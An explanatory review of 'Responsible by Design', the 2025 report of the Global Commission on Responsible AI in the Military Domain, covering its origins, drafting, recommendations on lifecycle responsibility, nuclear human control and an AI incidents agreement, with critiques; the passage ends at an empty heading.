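# "Responsible by Design": the 2025 report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain

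## Who wrote the report, and what were they asked to do?

*Responsible by Design* is a report on how states, armed forces and companies should govern military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Its authors are the chair and 17 members of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM, or "the Commission"), which the Dutch foreign ministry set up. They published it on 24 September 2025. Their main message is that developers have to build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage, and that the armed forces that use it have to organise themselves around the same requirements. The commissioners call this responsibility by design.

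### The gap it was meant to fill

Most military AI falls outside two international discussions, one about civilian AI and the other about autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated. The newest parts of the civilian discussion are a UN scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Both cover only the non-military domain. A group of government experts discusses autonomous weapon systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms.

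A lot of military software falls outside both conversations. GC REAIM sorts military AI into twelve activities, only one of which covers weapons and the vehicles and aircraft that carry them. The others include recruitment, logistics, medicine, intelligence, cyber operations and command. The awkward case is the decision support system, which analyses data and suggests actions to military decision-makers. Singapore's armed forces, for example, are testing a command system that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options. The commissioners also cite reports that such software is widely used in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine. If a human still gives the order, such a system is not an autonomous weapon, but it may strongly influence who gets killed.

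Existing law covers some of this. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies whatever the technology. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare (an "Article 36 review"), but a tool that only sorts intelligence or plans supplies may fall outside those categories and never be reviewed.

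### The REAIM summits

The Commission grew out of a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. According to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), that summit resulted from a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament called on the government to work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons.

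The result, the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), was a much softer statement of 25 points that does not contain the word "weapon". Its supporters commit to keeping humans responsible and accountable for decisions that involve AI. They invite states to write national strategies and principles, and ask companies and researchers to share good practice. They also concede that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what AI will mean for military affairs, and that adopting it too early or too late carries dangers.

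The Commission counts 58 states that endorsed the non-binding pledge. Hoekstra, then the Dutch foreign minister, claimed more than 60 in his *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023). Courthouse News reported that the United States and China had both signed, while twenty states that attended had not signed by the end of the summit.

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, and 63 states endorsed its result, the Blueprint for Action. The Blueprint, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), is shorter (20 points) and much more specific. It lists AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat, and cyber, electronic and information warfare as uses that may deserve particular attention. Endorsing states stress that humans must keep control of every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons, and affirm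 that responsibility can never pass to a machine. They also encourage legal reviews and confidence-building measures, which are steps to lower the risk of war through accident or misreading, such as sharing information or agreeing on conduct.

It still consists of affirmations and commitments to talk further. In one point, it even stresses that work on responsible AI should not hamper military research and development.

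### The Commission and its members

The Dutch government announced the Commission at the 2023 summit, and the Commission names the Dutch foreign ministry as its founder. The Hindu's *REAIM summit* credited the decision to found it to the signatories of the Call to Action, but the Call to Action contains no such clause. The ministry asked the Commission to build mutual understanding among the separate communities that work on military AI and to make concrete recommendations to states, militaries and industry, but gave it no mandate to negotiate.

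Recruitment took a while. Yun Byung-se, who became chair, was approached in early 2024. He had been South Korea's foreign minister from 2013 to 2017, after a long diplomatic career. *GC REAIM Chair* sets out that career and was published by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute that ran the Commission's secretariat at the ministry's request. In September 2024, Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta joins the Netherlands' Global Commission on Responsible AI* still described the Commission as having around fifteen members and Yun as a co-chair. It gave an initial term of two years and one main product, a strategic guidance report with short-term and long-term recommendations. The finished report lists a single chair, 17 commissioners and an advisory group of 31 experts.

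The Commission was more varied than the body of "preeminent AI scholars" that the Dutch government described in Netherlands and You's *Towards responsible AI in military domain*. Stuart Russell of the University of California and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are AI researchers, but the members also include international lawyers, an ethicist from Delft, an official from Ghana's data protection authority and Ng Pak Shun, a brigadier general at Singapore's defence ministry. HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* lists four commissioners for North America, three each for Europe, Africa and Asia, two for Latin America, and one each for the Middle East and Oceania. It lists no Russian affiliations.

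The commissioners started with different approaches to autonomous weapons. In 2023, Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, published an article titled *Banning Autonomous Weapons: A Legal and Ethical Mandate*. Russell argued in *Nature* the same year that Russia's war in Ukraine shows why the world must enact a ban. The report's notes cite both articles, along with several papers on confidence-building measures by Michael Horowitz, a commissioner from the University of Pennsylvania. These measures manage the risks of systems that states continue to use, whereas a ban would prohibit the systems, but recommending such measures does not mean Horowitz opposes a ban.

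At a UN event on the report in October 2025, Horowitz backed a binding instrument on human control of nuclear weapons. According to UNODA's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the UN disarmament office's summary of the event, Horowitz also thought all states should be able to support the practical recommendations.

A report that all states could support was never likely to contain a ban on autonomous weapons. The five core recommendations mention these weapons only as a possible topic for a working group. In *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission* (2025), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, counted a prohibition on AI that autonomously selects and engages targets among the report's red lines. That reading is generous, because the commissioners were quoting a UN advisory body and did not make the prohibition a core recommendation.

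### How they drafted it

The Commission met in person five times: in Washington in July 2024, in Seoul that September, in Stellenbosch in November, then in Abu Dhabi, and finally in The Hague on 24 and 25 June 2025. The secretariat lists these meetings in HCSS's *Fifth GC REAIM Meeting The Hague*. The commissioners point out that the meetings took place in five regions of the world. The first and last also coincided with NATO summits.

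Between meetings the members worked in thematic groups led by eight commissioners, including O'Connell and Russell. A drafting committee of five (Thompson Chengeta, Denise Garcia, Horowitz, Jeroen van den Hoven and Jimena Sofia Viveros Alvarez) also had a central part in shaping the text, and Sofia Romansky of HCSS drafted it.

Members of the advisory group contributed 19 policy notes, on subjects such as generative AI in weapon systems and the legal principles behind responsible AI. The British foreign ministry paid for the series. The secretariat explains in HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications* that the experts chose their own topics and that the notes do not represent the views of the Commission as a whole. Still, the commissioners rely on them heavily, and many of the report's recommendations have a footnote to one.

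GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a paper sent to the UN Secretary-General while discussions were still under way, shows some of the disagreements. In it, only "a number of Commissioners and Experts" call the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications a red line. In the final report, the whole Commission makes a narrower request, that humans keep the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A state could put AI into its early-warning network and still meet that standard.

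The Commission gave outsiders two chances to object. In February and March 2025 it ran a "red teaming exercise", inviting people to attack a draft. In July and August it held a last round under a "silent procedure", which in diplomacy usually means that a text stands unless somebody objects before a deadline. Comments across the two rounds came from people at the International Committee of the Red Cross, the NATO Innovation Fund, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, among others.

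Six governments also commented, through their defence ministries, foreign ministries or both: Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom. The United States, China and Russia are not on the list. The acknowledgements name the commenters but do not include their requests or any changes the drafters made in response.

### How independent was it?

The commissioners write that the report reflects their "independent judgement", and that responsibility for its views and recommendations "rests solely with the Chair and Commissioners". The advisers, their employers and the governments that commented are therefore not responsible for its content.

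This seems right about who signed the text, but it needs some qualification as a description of the Commission's distance from governments. The Dutch foreign ministry founded the Commission, invited its members, picked its secretariat and commented on its draft, and the Dutch foreign and defence ministers wrote a foreword. South Korea, the chair's country, hosted the second summit and commented too. Spain, which also commented, was preparing the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026. Britain funded the policy notes, and Singapore's defence ministry commented on the text and employed one of its authors.

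The Commission was also close to the process it was advising on. It says in the submission that it helped produce the Seoul Blueprint, which acknowledges the Commission's establishment. At the close of the Seoul summit, South Korea said it looked forward to the Commission's recommendations the following year (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the Republic of Korea, 2024).

None of this shows that a government altered a recommendation, but it does suggest that the drafters most often heard the concerns of states already committed to the REAIM process. It is less clear what the absence of comments from the US, Chinese and Russian governments means. These three governments have the largest nuclear arsenals, and the report's only binding core proposal concerns nuclear weapons. Their absence doesn't establish that they opposed the report, and scholars based in the United States and China sat on the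 Commission.

### What the report contains

The report is 61 pages long. It opens with a short introduction and two background chapters, one on the technology and its military uses, the other on risks, opportunities and the applicable law. The commissioners adopt the definition of AI used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation: a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Most of their worries are about machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such systems can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and it is often hard to explain how they work.

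The fourth chapter contains the recommendations, ordered from general to specific. It begins with three guiding principles. Military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles. It must go through structured design and testing that leave humans responsible for all critical decisions. The people who build and use it must have the training and institutional support to exercise informed judgement.

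Five core recommendations follow:

1. Anchor military AI in ethical principles and existing international law.
2. Agree, at a legally binding level, that humans keep the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, with proper training and with testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the checks that a system does what it should.
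4. Establish a permanent dialogue on military AI among states, industry and civil society.
5. Develop a network of experts that helps states build up knowledge and capacity.

The next layer expands the third of these across the AI system lifecycle, from first conception to retirement. The commissioners use a nine-stage model from the IEEE Standards Association and name five activities that should continue throughout: legal and ethical evaluation, documentation of who is responsible for what, training, TEVV with maintenance, and risk assessment.

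The report's most detailed guidance is for particular groups of readers. The guidance for militaries covers matters such as rules of engagement and the disposal of old systems, and the guidance for policymakers covers national strategies and international institutions. A separate part for companies deals with dual-use products (those with both civilian and military applications), interface design, the make-up of development teams and technical standards.

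## What does responsibility by design require of militaries and companies?

Responsibility by design requires people to find and reduce risks early, because end users often lack the means to repair a flaw in a system's basic design. GC REAIM takes this point from the IEEE Standards Association, the engineering body whose lifecycle model it adopts. If a developer trains a system on poor data, for example, the officer who later uses it can't retrain it and may not notice that anything is wrong. Duties therefore have to fall on those who commission, design, buy and test a system as well as on those who use it. *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, applies similar reasoning to companies, whose design choices shape military AI well before any armed force deploys it.

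Under the second of the three guiding principles, developers should engineer systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". But the whole case for early duties is that operators, who come last in the chain, often can't correct what went wrong earlier, so placing ultimate responsibility with them fits the argument badly. Elsewhere the commissioners describe responsibility as shared among everyone who had a part in the system, which makes more sense.

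"Responsible by Design" calls for detailed rules that specify which uses of military AI are unlawful (core recommendation 1, anchor military AI in ethics and law). Much of the law already exists. The UN Charter limits when a state may use force. Once fighting starts, international humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, use only the means a legitimate military aim requires, and treat people humanely. Its proportionality rule also prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

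Under core recommendation 3, on national policies, governments would identify the points at which someone has to intervene and would give companies incentives to comply. States writing such policies can now consult UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026).

### Which uses matter most

Nobody can apply the full set of checks to every piece of military software, so the commissioners rate their twelve activities on four criteria. They ask how far a use differs from civilian AI, whether a failure could cost lives or do serious damage, how much the system relies on machine learning, and whether an error could spread to other systems. Two of the twelve rows look like this:

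| Activity | Military-specific | Safety-critical | Reliance on machine learning | Risk of cascading errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command, control and communications | High | High | High | High |
| Health and medicine | Low | High | Moderate | Low |

Command, control and communications is an obvious priority because every other operational activity depends on it. Health gets a lower priority because military medicine closely resembles civilian medicine, even though a mistake can kill a patient. One of the health examples is ReFit, an algorithm that controls resuscitation by itself using live readings of the patient's body. "Responsible by Design" seems to assume that civilian safeguards will prevent much of the harm, which is true only if field hospitals follow them.

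The commissioners give priority to four areas: command, control and communications; intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; weapons and the platforms that carry them; and cyber and information operations. They say research, procurement and training also need attention, because mistakes there carry over into later stages.

The ratings are collective judgements from the Commission's meetings and drafting, with no weights or cut-off score. The Commission rated AI that enhances soldiers' bodies or minds a high priority but left it out of the final four, apparently because other categories cover the same issues.

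### A targeting system, from first idea to retirement

A decision support system that proposes targets falls into at least two of the priority areas, since it uses intelligence and informs command decisions. GC REAIM uses decision support as its main case study. It distinguishes between systems that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen, and those that recommend what to do. A targeting tool makes recommendations, usually based on its own descriptions and predictions.

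Most of the dangers in the case study come from how people respond to the system's output. Officers may accept a recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias) or leave the hard thinking to the machine (cognitive offloading). An early estimate of civilian casualties can keep influencing their judgement after new data has replaced it (anchoring). Over time, commanders may lose the ability to judge proportionality without help. The commissioners want designers to address these biases too, because people are often unaware of them and training users will not be enough.

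They describe the nine lifecycle stages and the people involved separately. For a targeting system the two combine roughly as follows, though stages can overlap or change order:

| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Policymakers, commanders, lawyers | Decide why the force needs the tool and what limits apply to it |
| Research and development | Developers, lawyers | Collect and check data, build the tool and its interface, run early tests and legal reviews |
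| Procurement | Acquisition officials | Check that the tool and its data meet the military's needs, and test again |
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Testers, developers | Confirm that it does its intended job under the intended conditions |
| Education and human-system integration | Trainers, developers | Teach political leaders, commanders and operators how to work with it |
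| Political and strategic considerations | Political leaders, top commanders | Learn its operating limits and how it could fail |
| Operational command | Operational commanders | Decide when units may use it, watch for declining performance, order maintenance |
| Tactical use | Field units | Monitor it as their training prescribes and know its failure modes |
| Review, reuse or retirement | Commanders, developers | Decide whether to keep, change or withdraw it |

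### Five activities that continue throughout

Legal and ethical evaluation starts at the planning stage, when lawyers and ethicists help write a plan for meeting each obligation over the system's life. For the targeting tool, they might ask how it will recognise somebody who is surrendering, because the commissioners warn that models may misread surrender or injury.

The commissioners consider Article 36 legal reviews valuable but possibly insufficient alone, given how much military technology companies now develop. By the time a state conducts the review, a company may already have chosen the training data and architecture. The commissioners therefore recommend structured evaluations of ethical, operational and legal risks before deployment. They also recommend legal audits after deployment, since court rulings, norms and treaties can change while a system is in service.

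Next, each organisation documents the roles and responsibilities of everyone involved, so that nobody can later claim that a decision was someone else's. Audit trails record when humans intervened, as well as the model's configuration, training data, software patches and outputs. After a bad strike, an investigator could reconstruct which version of the targeting tool proposed the target and who approved it. Incident reports cover malfunctions, strange behaviour and enemy tampering.

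Civilian developers already write "model cards", which summarise a model's performance, limits and intended uses, and "data sheets", which describe where a dataset came from. The commissioners approve of both but don't think they are enough for military use, where data may be classified, opponents try to deceive the system, and the output may lead to someone's death.

Training has to prepare people to disagree with a system's output. It should teach them to spot bias and maintain the skills that automation erodes, and operating procedures should match what they have learned. Proportionality assessments should remain based on human judgement. The commissioners also suggest "human readiness levels", a scale for how ready a system is for people to use, similar to existing scales for technical maturity.

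Even well-trained staff will struggle with an interface that pushes them towards agreement, and some of the report's design techniques address this. In one of them, operator contestability, the system or an outside source supplies "defeaters", signals that give the operator grounds to question or override an output. A targeting tool might show that its imagery is three days old, or that a second sensor disagrees. The commissioners recommend this only "when operationally viable", and commanders under time pressure could easily decide that defeaters aren't viable.

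Hard-choice flagging applies when no option is clearly better than the others. Suppose one strike plan puts more civilians at risk and another exposes friendly troops. The system flags the case and passes it to a human instead of picking a plan itself. This only works if designers can build software that detects hard choices, which is difficult. If the software misses one, the officer sees what looks like an ordinary recommendation.

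The standard for TEVV is that decision-makers should be able to trust an AI system as much as a comparable system without AI. This is very demanding, for reasons that Goussac and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Conventional hardware gives the same output for the same input, so testers can measure and repeat its behaviour. Formal verification is hard to apply to machine learning, so testers are left with simulations and field trials, which reveal only some of the ways a system can fail. Systems that go on learning in service need more frequent tests, including checks after each significant update. Neither author is a complete outsider, since Boulanin advised the Commission and Goussac commented on its draft.

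Risk assessment, the last of the five, should be more thorough where the concern is greater. GC REAIM wants standardised assessments that are compatible with civilian ones, and a database of AI capabilities and their risks in different settings. States could use the database to decide which uses to permit or prohibit. The commissioners describe Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment for civilian government systems as a model. It sorts systems into four impact levels, sets safeguards for each level and requires officials to publish the results. The commissioners don't define levels for military systems.

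### Extra duties for armed forces and companies

Armed forces should also document the commander's intent (the purpose a commander wants to achieve) at each stage of a system's lifecycle, and record the system's intended use before anyone uses it. They should update their rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and how troops may use force.

If a targeting tool produces an unexpected result, staff should check whether its users followed doctrine and reconsider whether the tool is suitable at all. The tool should alert operators when it encounters an unforeseen situation that could threaten civilians or other protected people. Regular after-action reviews provide lessons for the next operation, and operators need a secure channel for reporting misuse. The commissioners also ask militaries to plan early for disposal, including wiping data and dismantling hardware.

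Companies should involve future users early in the design process, test the product in varied conditions, and let staff raise ethical objections. They should measure error rates across protected categories of people, as far as secrecy allows. They should also set rules for what they disclose to clients about military and dual-use products, though the commissioners don't specify what clients need to know.

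Makers of general-purpose AI have a harder job. GC REAIM asks them for safeguards against unlawful repurposing and for ways to track military repurposing so that governments can monitor where systems end up. A company that sells access through its own servers can see some of what its customers do, but it mostly can't see how people use a model it has published for anyone to download. For example, the report's table of uses lists ChatBIT, an intelligence tool that researchers at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science built on Meta's Llama model.

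### Who answers for an unlawful strike?

Suppose an officer approves a target that the tool proposed, and it turns out to be a family home. The commissioners discuss several parties who might be held accountable.

The simplest case is the state, which remains responsible for unlawful acts by its own forces even if software influenced or carried out the decision. An officer can be prosecuted for war crimes, but a court must establish the officer's state of mind, and someone who honestly believed a wrong recommendation may not have had the required intent. Commanders are liable for crimes by people under their control if they knew or should have known and failed to act. The commissioners stress that this doctrine concerns authority between humans, so a court can't treat software as a subordinate. They concede that some elements may need adjusting as AI changes how people in a chain of command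 relate to each other.

The company has no direct liability under international law, only evolving expectations of due diligence to meet. So the state would be responsible for the strike, while every individual involved might have a defence and the company would be liable, at most, under domestic law and its contract. This makes the audit trail especially important, because it may be the only evidence of whether the officer ignored a warning or never received one.

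Human approval also means little if the person approves decisions without scrutiny. The commissioners insist that people must know enough about the facts, the moral considerations and the consequences to justify a decision. They don't suggest how much time an officer should have for each target.

The commissioners are sceptical of claims that AI makes targeting safer for civilians, and find little empirical evidence for them. They also write that evidence shows repeated failures to meet legal obligations, including the misclassification of civilians. That may well be right, but the notes cite a 2021 book chapter by one of the commissioners and a survey of AI policy in 80 countries, which are weak evidence for a claim about battlefield performance.

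### How much of this would bind anyone?

Existing law already binds states. Almost everything responsibility by design adds is a recommendation, which companies in particular can ignore. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) is also voluntary.

GC REAIM's best answer is procurement. States can require suppliers to show early on that they have reduced the risks, and write this into contracts. The defence ministry is often a supplier's most important customer, so a supplier that would ignore a voluntary code has good reason to meet a condition of sale. Goussac and Boulanin develop the idea, pointing to the moment when the military specifies what it wants and to the contract, which settles what the supplier has to prove and who is accountable for which failures. A ministry could, for example, refuse to accept a targeting tool that keeps no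 log of human decisions.

This works only if the buyer is willing to wait. Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told a British parliamentary committee that AI products take weeks or months to develop, while traditional procurement can take decades. In January 2026 the US Secretary of War directed his department to become an "AI-first" force. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how states that are speeding up procurement apply their commitments on responsible AI. Companies may also influence the rules. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) discusses the danger of this happening in multilateral talks.

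The commissioners also specify neither an acceptable error rate for a targeting tool nor a confidence level below which it should give no output. They have a reasonable excuse, since a framework by two of their contributors distinguishes 75 contexts for military AI, and a universal threshold would probably be too strict for some and too lax for others. But they could have proposed a method for setting thresholds, or worked through an example using their own case study. Goussac and Boulanin ask states to do this work by publishing the error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols they expect of suppliers.

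Secrecy may be the hardest problem. The commissioners accept that full public disclosure is impossible for classified systems, and they recommend adapted documentation, qualified staff who can explain it to commanders, and reporting channels inside the chain of command. These measures help a military that wants to check itself, but they do little for a parliament or court that suspects it isn't doing so. The guidance names no independent body with the clearance to read the logs. The commissioners also propose an international incident repository, but it would depend on what states chose to share.

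### Claims about AI that have dated

Some claims in "Responsible by Design" about what AI can do were doubtful in September 2025 and look more doubtful at the end of 2026. The commissioners wrote that AI might not yet offer someone seeking biological or chemical weapons much more than an internet search. That no longer describes leading models fairly, because they work through technical problems instead of just retrieving text. The commissioners also knew of no AI system in regular use for decisions on national strategy, although their own table lists British use of Palantir's software to support the 2025 Strategic Defence Review.

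The unqualified claim that AI systems cannot interpret intent or assess context matters more for the targeting example. Current models routinely do both in civilian work, though this doesn't show that they can do so reliably in combat. The legal argument for human responsibility still holds, because the law places duties on states and people however capable the software becomes. But the claim could cause problems in training, because an officer who is taught that the tool can't assess context, and then watches it do so correctly a hundred times, may well stop checking its output.

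## What did the report propose internationally, and how did it judge the REAIM summits?

The commissioners asked for legally binding rules on nuclear weapons and on accidents involving military AI. Most of their other international proposals are for meetings, experts and shared records, which states could arrange without a treaty.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Under core recommendation 2, states would agree "at a legally binding level" that humans keep the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. GC REAIM justifies this only briefly, saying that such decisions require moral, legal and strategic considerations. Most of the argument comes earlier, in a discussion of nuclear stability. AI could process warning data faster, giving leaders more time to think in a crisis. But an enemy might feed false signals to a command system connected to wider networks, and a state that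 fears losing its arsenal in a very fast attack has a reason to fire first.

In a famous near miss in 1983, a Soviet early-warning system that did not use machine learning reported an incoming American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead. Horowitz (2026) returned to the case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, after the Commission had finished its work. The worry is that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust a more sophisticated machine, or that a military might remove the watch officer altogether.

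Petrov only interpreted a warning, though, and the recommendation doesn't clearly cover early-warning systems. The commissioners' explanation is slightly broader than their heading, since it refers to "critical decisions" about nuclear use. Some non-binding statements already go further. The Seoul Blueprint covers every action critical to such a decision, and in 2022 the US Department of Defense promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The commissioners therefore wanted a firmer commitment that covered less. That may be sensible, because a narrow rule is easier to put into a treaty.

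The commission also thought that the main nuclear powers already agreed, writing in a footnote that France, China, Russia, Britain and the United States have all committed to human control in some form. It cites a working paper that France, Britain and the United States submitted to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022, and a Reuters report on the November 2024 meeting at which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither document is evidence of a Russian commitment.

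The Biden–Xi understanding matters most of these because it was between rivals. It grew out of talks on AI risk that the two leaders had agreed to hold a year earlier. But it was a political statement, and Biden left office two months later.

The commissioners ask for a binding agreement in the heading, but weaken the request underneath by saying that states could make the commitment through "either national policy declarations or an international agreement". A policy declaration usually isn't binding, and a later government can withdraw it. In 1974, however, the International Court of Justice held that France's public promises to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere were legally binding because France had intended them to be. The commissioners could have asked for binding declarations, but they don't mention the possibility. Under the current wording, the three Western powers could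 answer that they already did in 2022 what the commissioners ask.

The commissioners also don't suggest how anyone would check compliance, which would be difficult because no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its launch procedures. Horowitz adds that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it is to automate in risky ways. If so, states with small or vulnerable arsenals need the commitment most. The footnote doesn't mention India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

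### An agreement to prevent AI incidents

The other binding proposal is an AI Incidents Agreement, intended to stop an accident or a misread manoeuvre from growing into a war. It appears in the guidance for policymakers rather than among the core recommendations. The commissioners ask states to negotiate an agreement that would include "degrees of transparency on AI during peacetime". They don't define an incident or outline any terms, but they name as a model the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972.

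In the late 1960s, ships of the two navies had bumped into each other, and ships and aircraft on both sides had made threatening moves. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the agreement that followed mostly set rules of conduct. Captains had to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and use accepted international signals. They could not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. Each side had to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints went through naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or the weapons they carried.

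The yearly meeting continued through periods of tension. The naval historian Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that in April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of harassing the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. The navy's chief considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the Americans went, though they declined the more lavish social events. Secretary of the Navy John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, the practices stopped. The Americans also changed how their own aircraft approached Soviet bombers. The two navies were still meeting in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies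 Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

GC REAIM credits the agreement with dramatically reducing the risk of unintended clashes and making nuclear war less likely. The evidence for fewer clashes is decent. Lehman observed in 1985 that incidents were far rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s, though other things had changed too. Nobody can measure the effect on the probability of nuclear war. Dangerous flying also continued. An article for the U.S. Naval Institute lists several close passes by Russian aircraft in 2016 and 2017, including one within 200 yards of the USS Porter. It traces part of the problem to 1972, when the Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances and the Americans insisted on general rules of conduct.

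How well would this work for AI? The 1972 rules were about behaviour that the other side could see, so neither navy needed to know what was inside the other's ships. That suits some military AI much better than the rest:

| What the 1972 agreement relied on | Uncrewed ships and aircraft | Software inside a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Forces meet each other in the open | Yes | No |
| The other side can record a violation | Yes, with radar and video | Rarely, since the software leaves no visible trace |
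| A navy can tell its people to stop | Yes, by changing the program, though a later update could undo the change | Yes, but a rival couldn't tell |

An incidents agreement could therefore cover a drone that flies too close to a destroyer, but it would do little about a decision support system that misclassifies an exercise as an attack and recommends that a general respond. Of the four areas the commissioners want to govern first, weapons and the platforms that carry them fit the model best, while command systems, intelligence and cyber operations mostly don't fit it.

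The old rules would need rewriting even for drones. A human pilot can interpret an instruction to use "the greatest caution and prudence", but a programmer needs a distance in metres, so negotiators would probably have to reopen the dispute over fixed distances. Horowitz and Paul Scharre described a related problem in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A sailor can understand an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, whereas an autonomous vessel follows its program even when the program no longer makes sense. Their claim that machines cannot understand broad guidance is now dated, but a navy still can't anticipate every situation its vessels will meet.

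Intent is even harder to establish. If an uncrewed boat rams a frigate, its owner can always blame the software. The owner could release the boat's logs to prove that the software was at fault, but the logs might reveal how the boat works, and the other side would have to trust that they were genuine.

This would require the commissioners' "degrees of transparency", which is a much bigger request than anything in the 1972 agreement. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker and colleagues (2023) report on a workshop that looked for such measures for general-purpose AI models. The participants' suggestions included crisis hotlines, sharing incident reports and publishing descriptions of models. None of these requires inspectors, but all depend on states or companies choosing to be open.

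The commissioners address all states at once, but a smaller agreement looks more realistic. In the 2026 article, Horowitz describes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement as a forum where states share information about deploying systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. Agreements on incidents at sea also spread between pairs of states. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed bilateral ones with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

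There was also little groundwork. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible. At a workshop the grant helped fund, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the years before. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) later discussed such measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific.

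### A permanent dialogue and an expert network

The permanent dialogue in core recommendation 4 would start from a yearly REAIM meeting and could later move to an existing secretariat or into the United Nations. Each working group could take one subject, such as decision support, cyber operations or autonomous weapons. States would exchange good practice and use simulations to practise handling crises. If they agreed on red lines, they could create technical bodies to help govern them.

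The choice of forum matters more than the commissioners acknowledge. In December 2024, 159 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI, about two and a half times as many as had endorsed the Seoul Blueprint. A UN process would therefore reach many governments that REAIM doesn't. But states run UN disarmament talks, and companies usually have a much smaller part in them than they had at the REAIM summits. Since companies build most of the technology, their smaller role would be a real loss. The commissioners want a dialogue that is both multilateral and open to industry, and they leave states to decide where to hold it.

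The expert network in core recommendation 5 would cover different regions and have a central hub. Its members would maintain the incident repository and collections of definitions, testing standards, national policies and good practice. The idea has some support in arms control research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that scholars look to norms, transparency and expert communities where formal verification is impractical. The commissioners also want a scientific panel on military AI, modelled on the UN's panel on civilian AI, and mention that a future international agency could promote common standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for aviation.

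Some of these proposals would require a lot from states. The commissioners' sample entry for a database of military AI has eleven headings, which for weapon systems include descriptions of the code and of how the algorithms work. Few armed forces would give that information to an international hub. A state might share general lessons from testing, which would still help a small military buying its first AI system.

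The most useful proposal in "Responsible by Design" may be a "Military Readiness Assessment Methodology", which gets a single line. States would assess their own progress and then have other states review it. Peer review can't force governments to change, but it would at least make them explain themselves to people who know the subject. The commissioners don't say whether the results would be public.

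The commissioners leave the final legal form open. One option is soft law, meaning written commitments that aren't legally binding, with a mechanism to help states carry them out. Their model is UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which comes with a readiness assessment for governments. The other option is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. The UN climate convention of 1992 worked this way, with the Kyoto Protocol adding emission targets five years later. For soft law, the commissioners suggest opening preparatory discussions on turning shared principles into "measurable practices" as a first step. They give no first step for the convention, which is meant for states that want "a more universal regulatory system", and they don't say what it would contain.

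### Why is there no ban on autonomous weapons?

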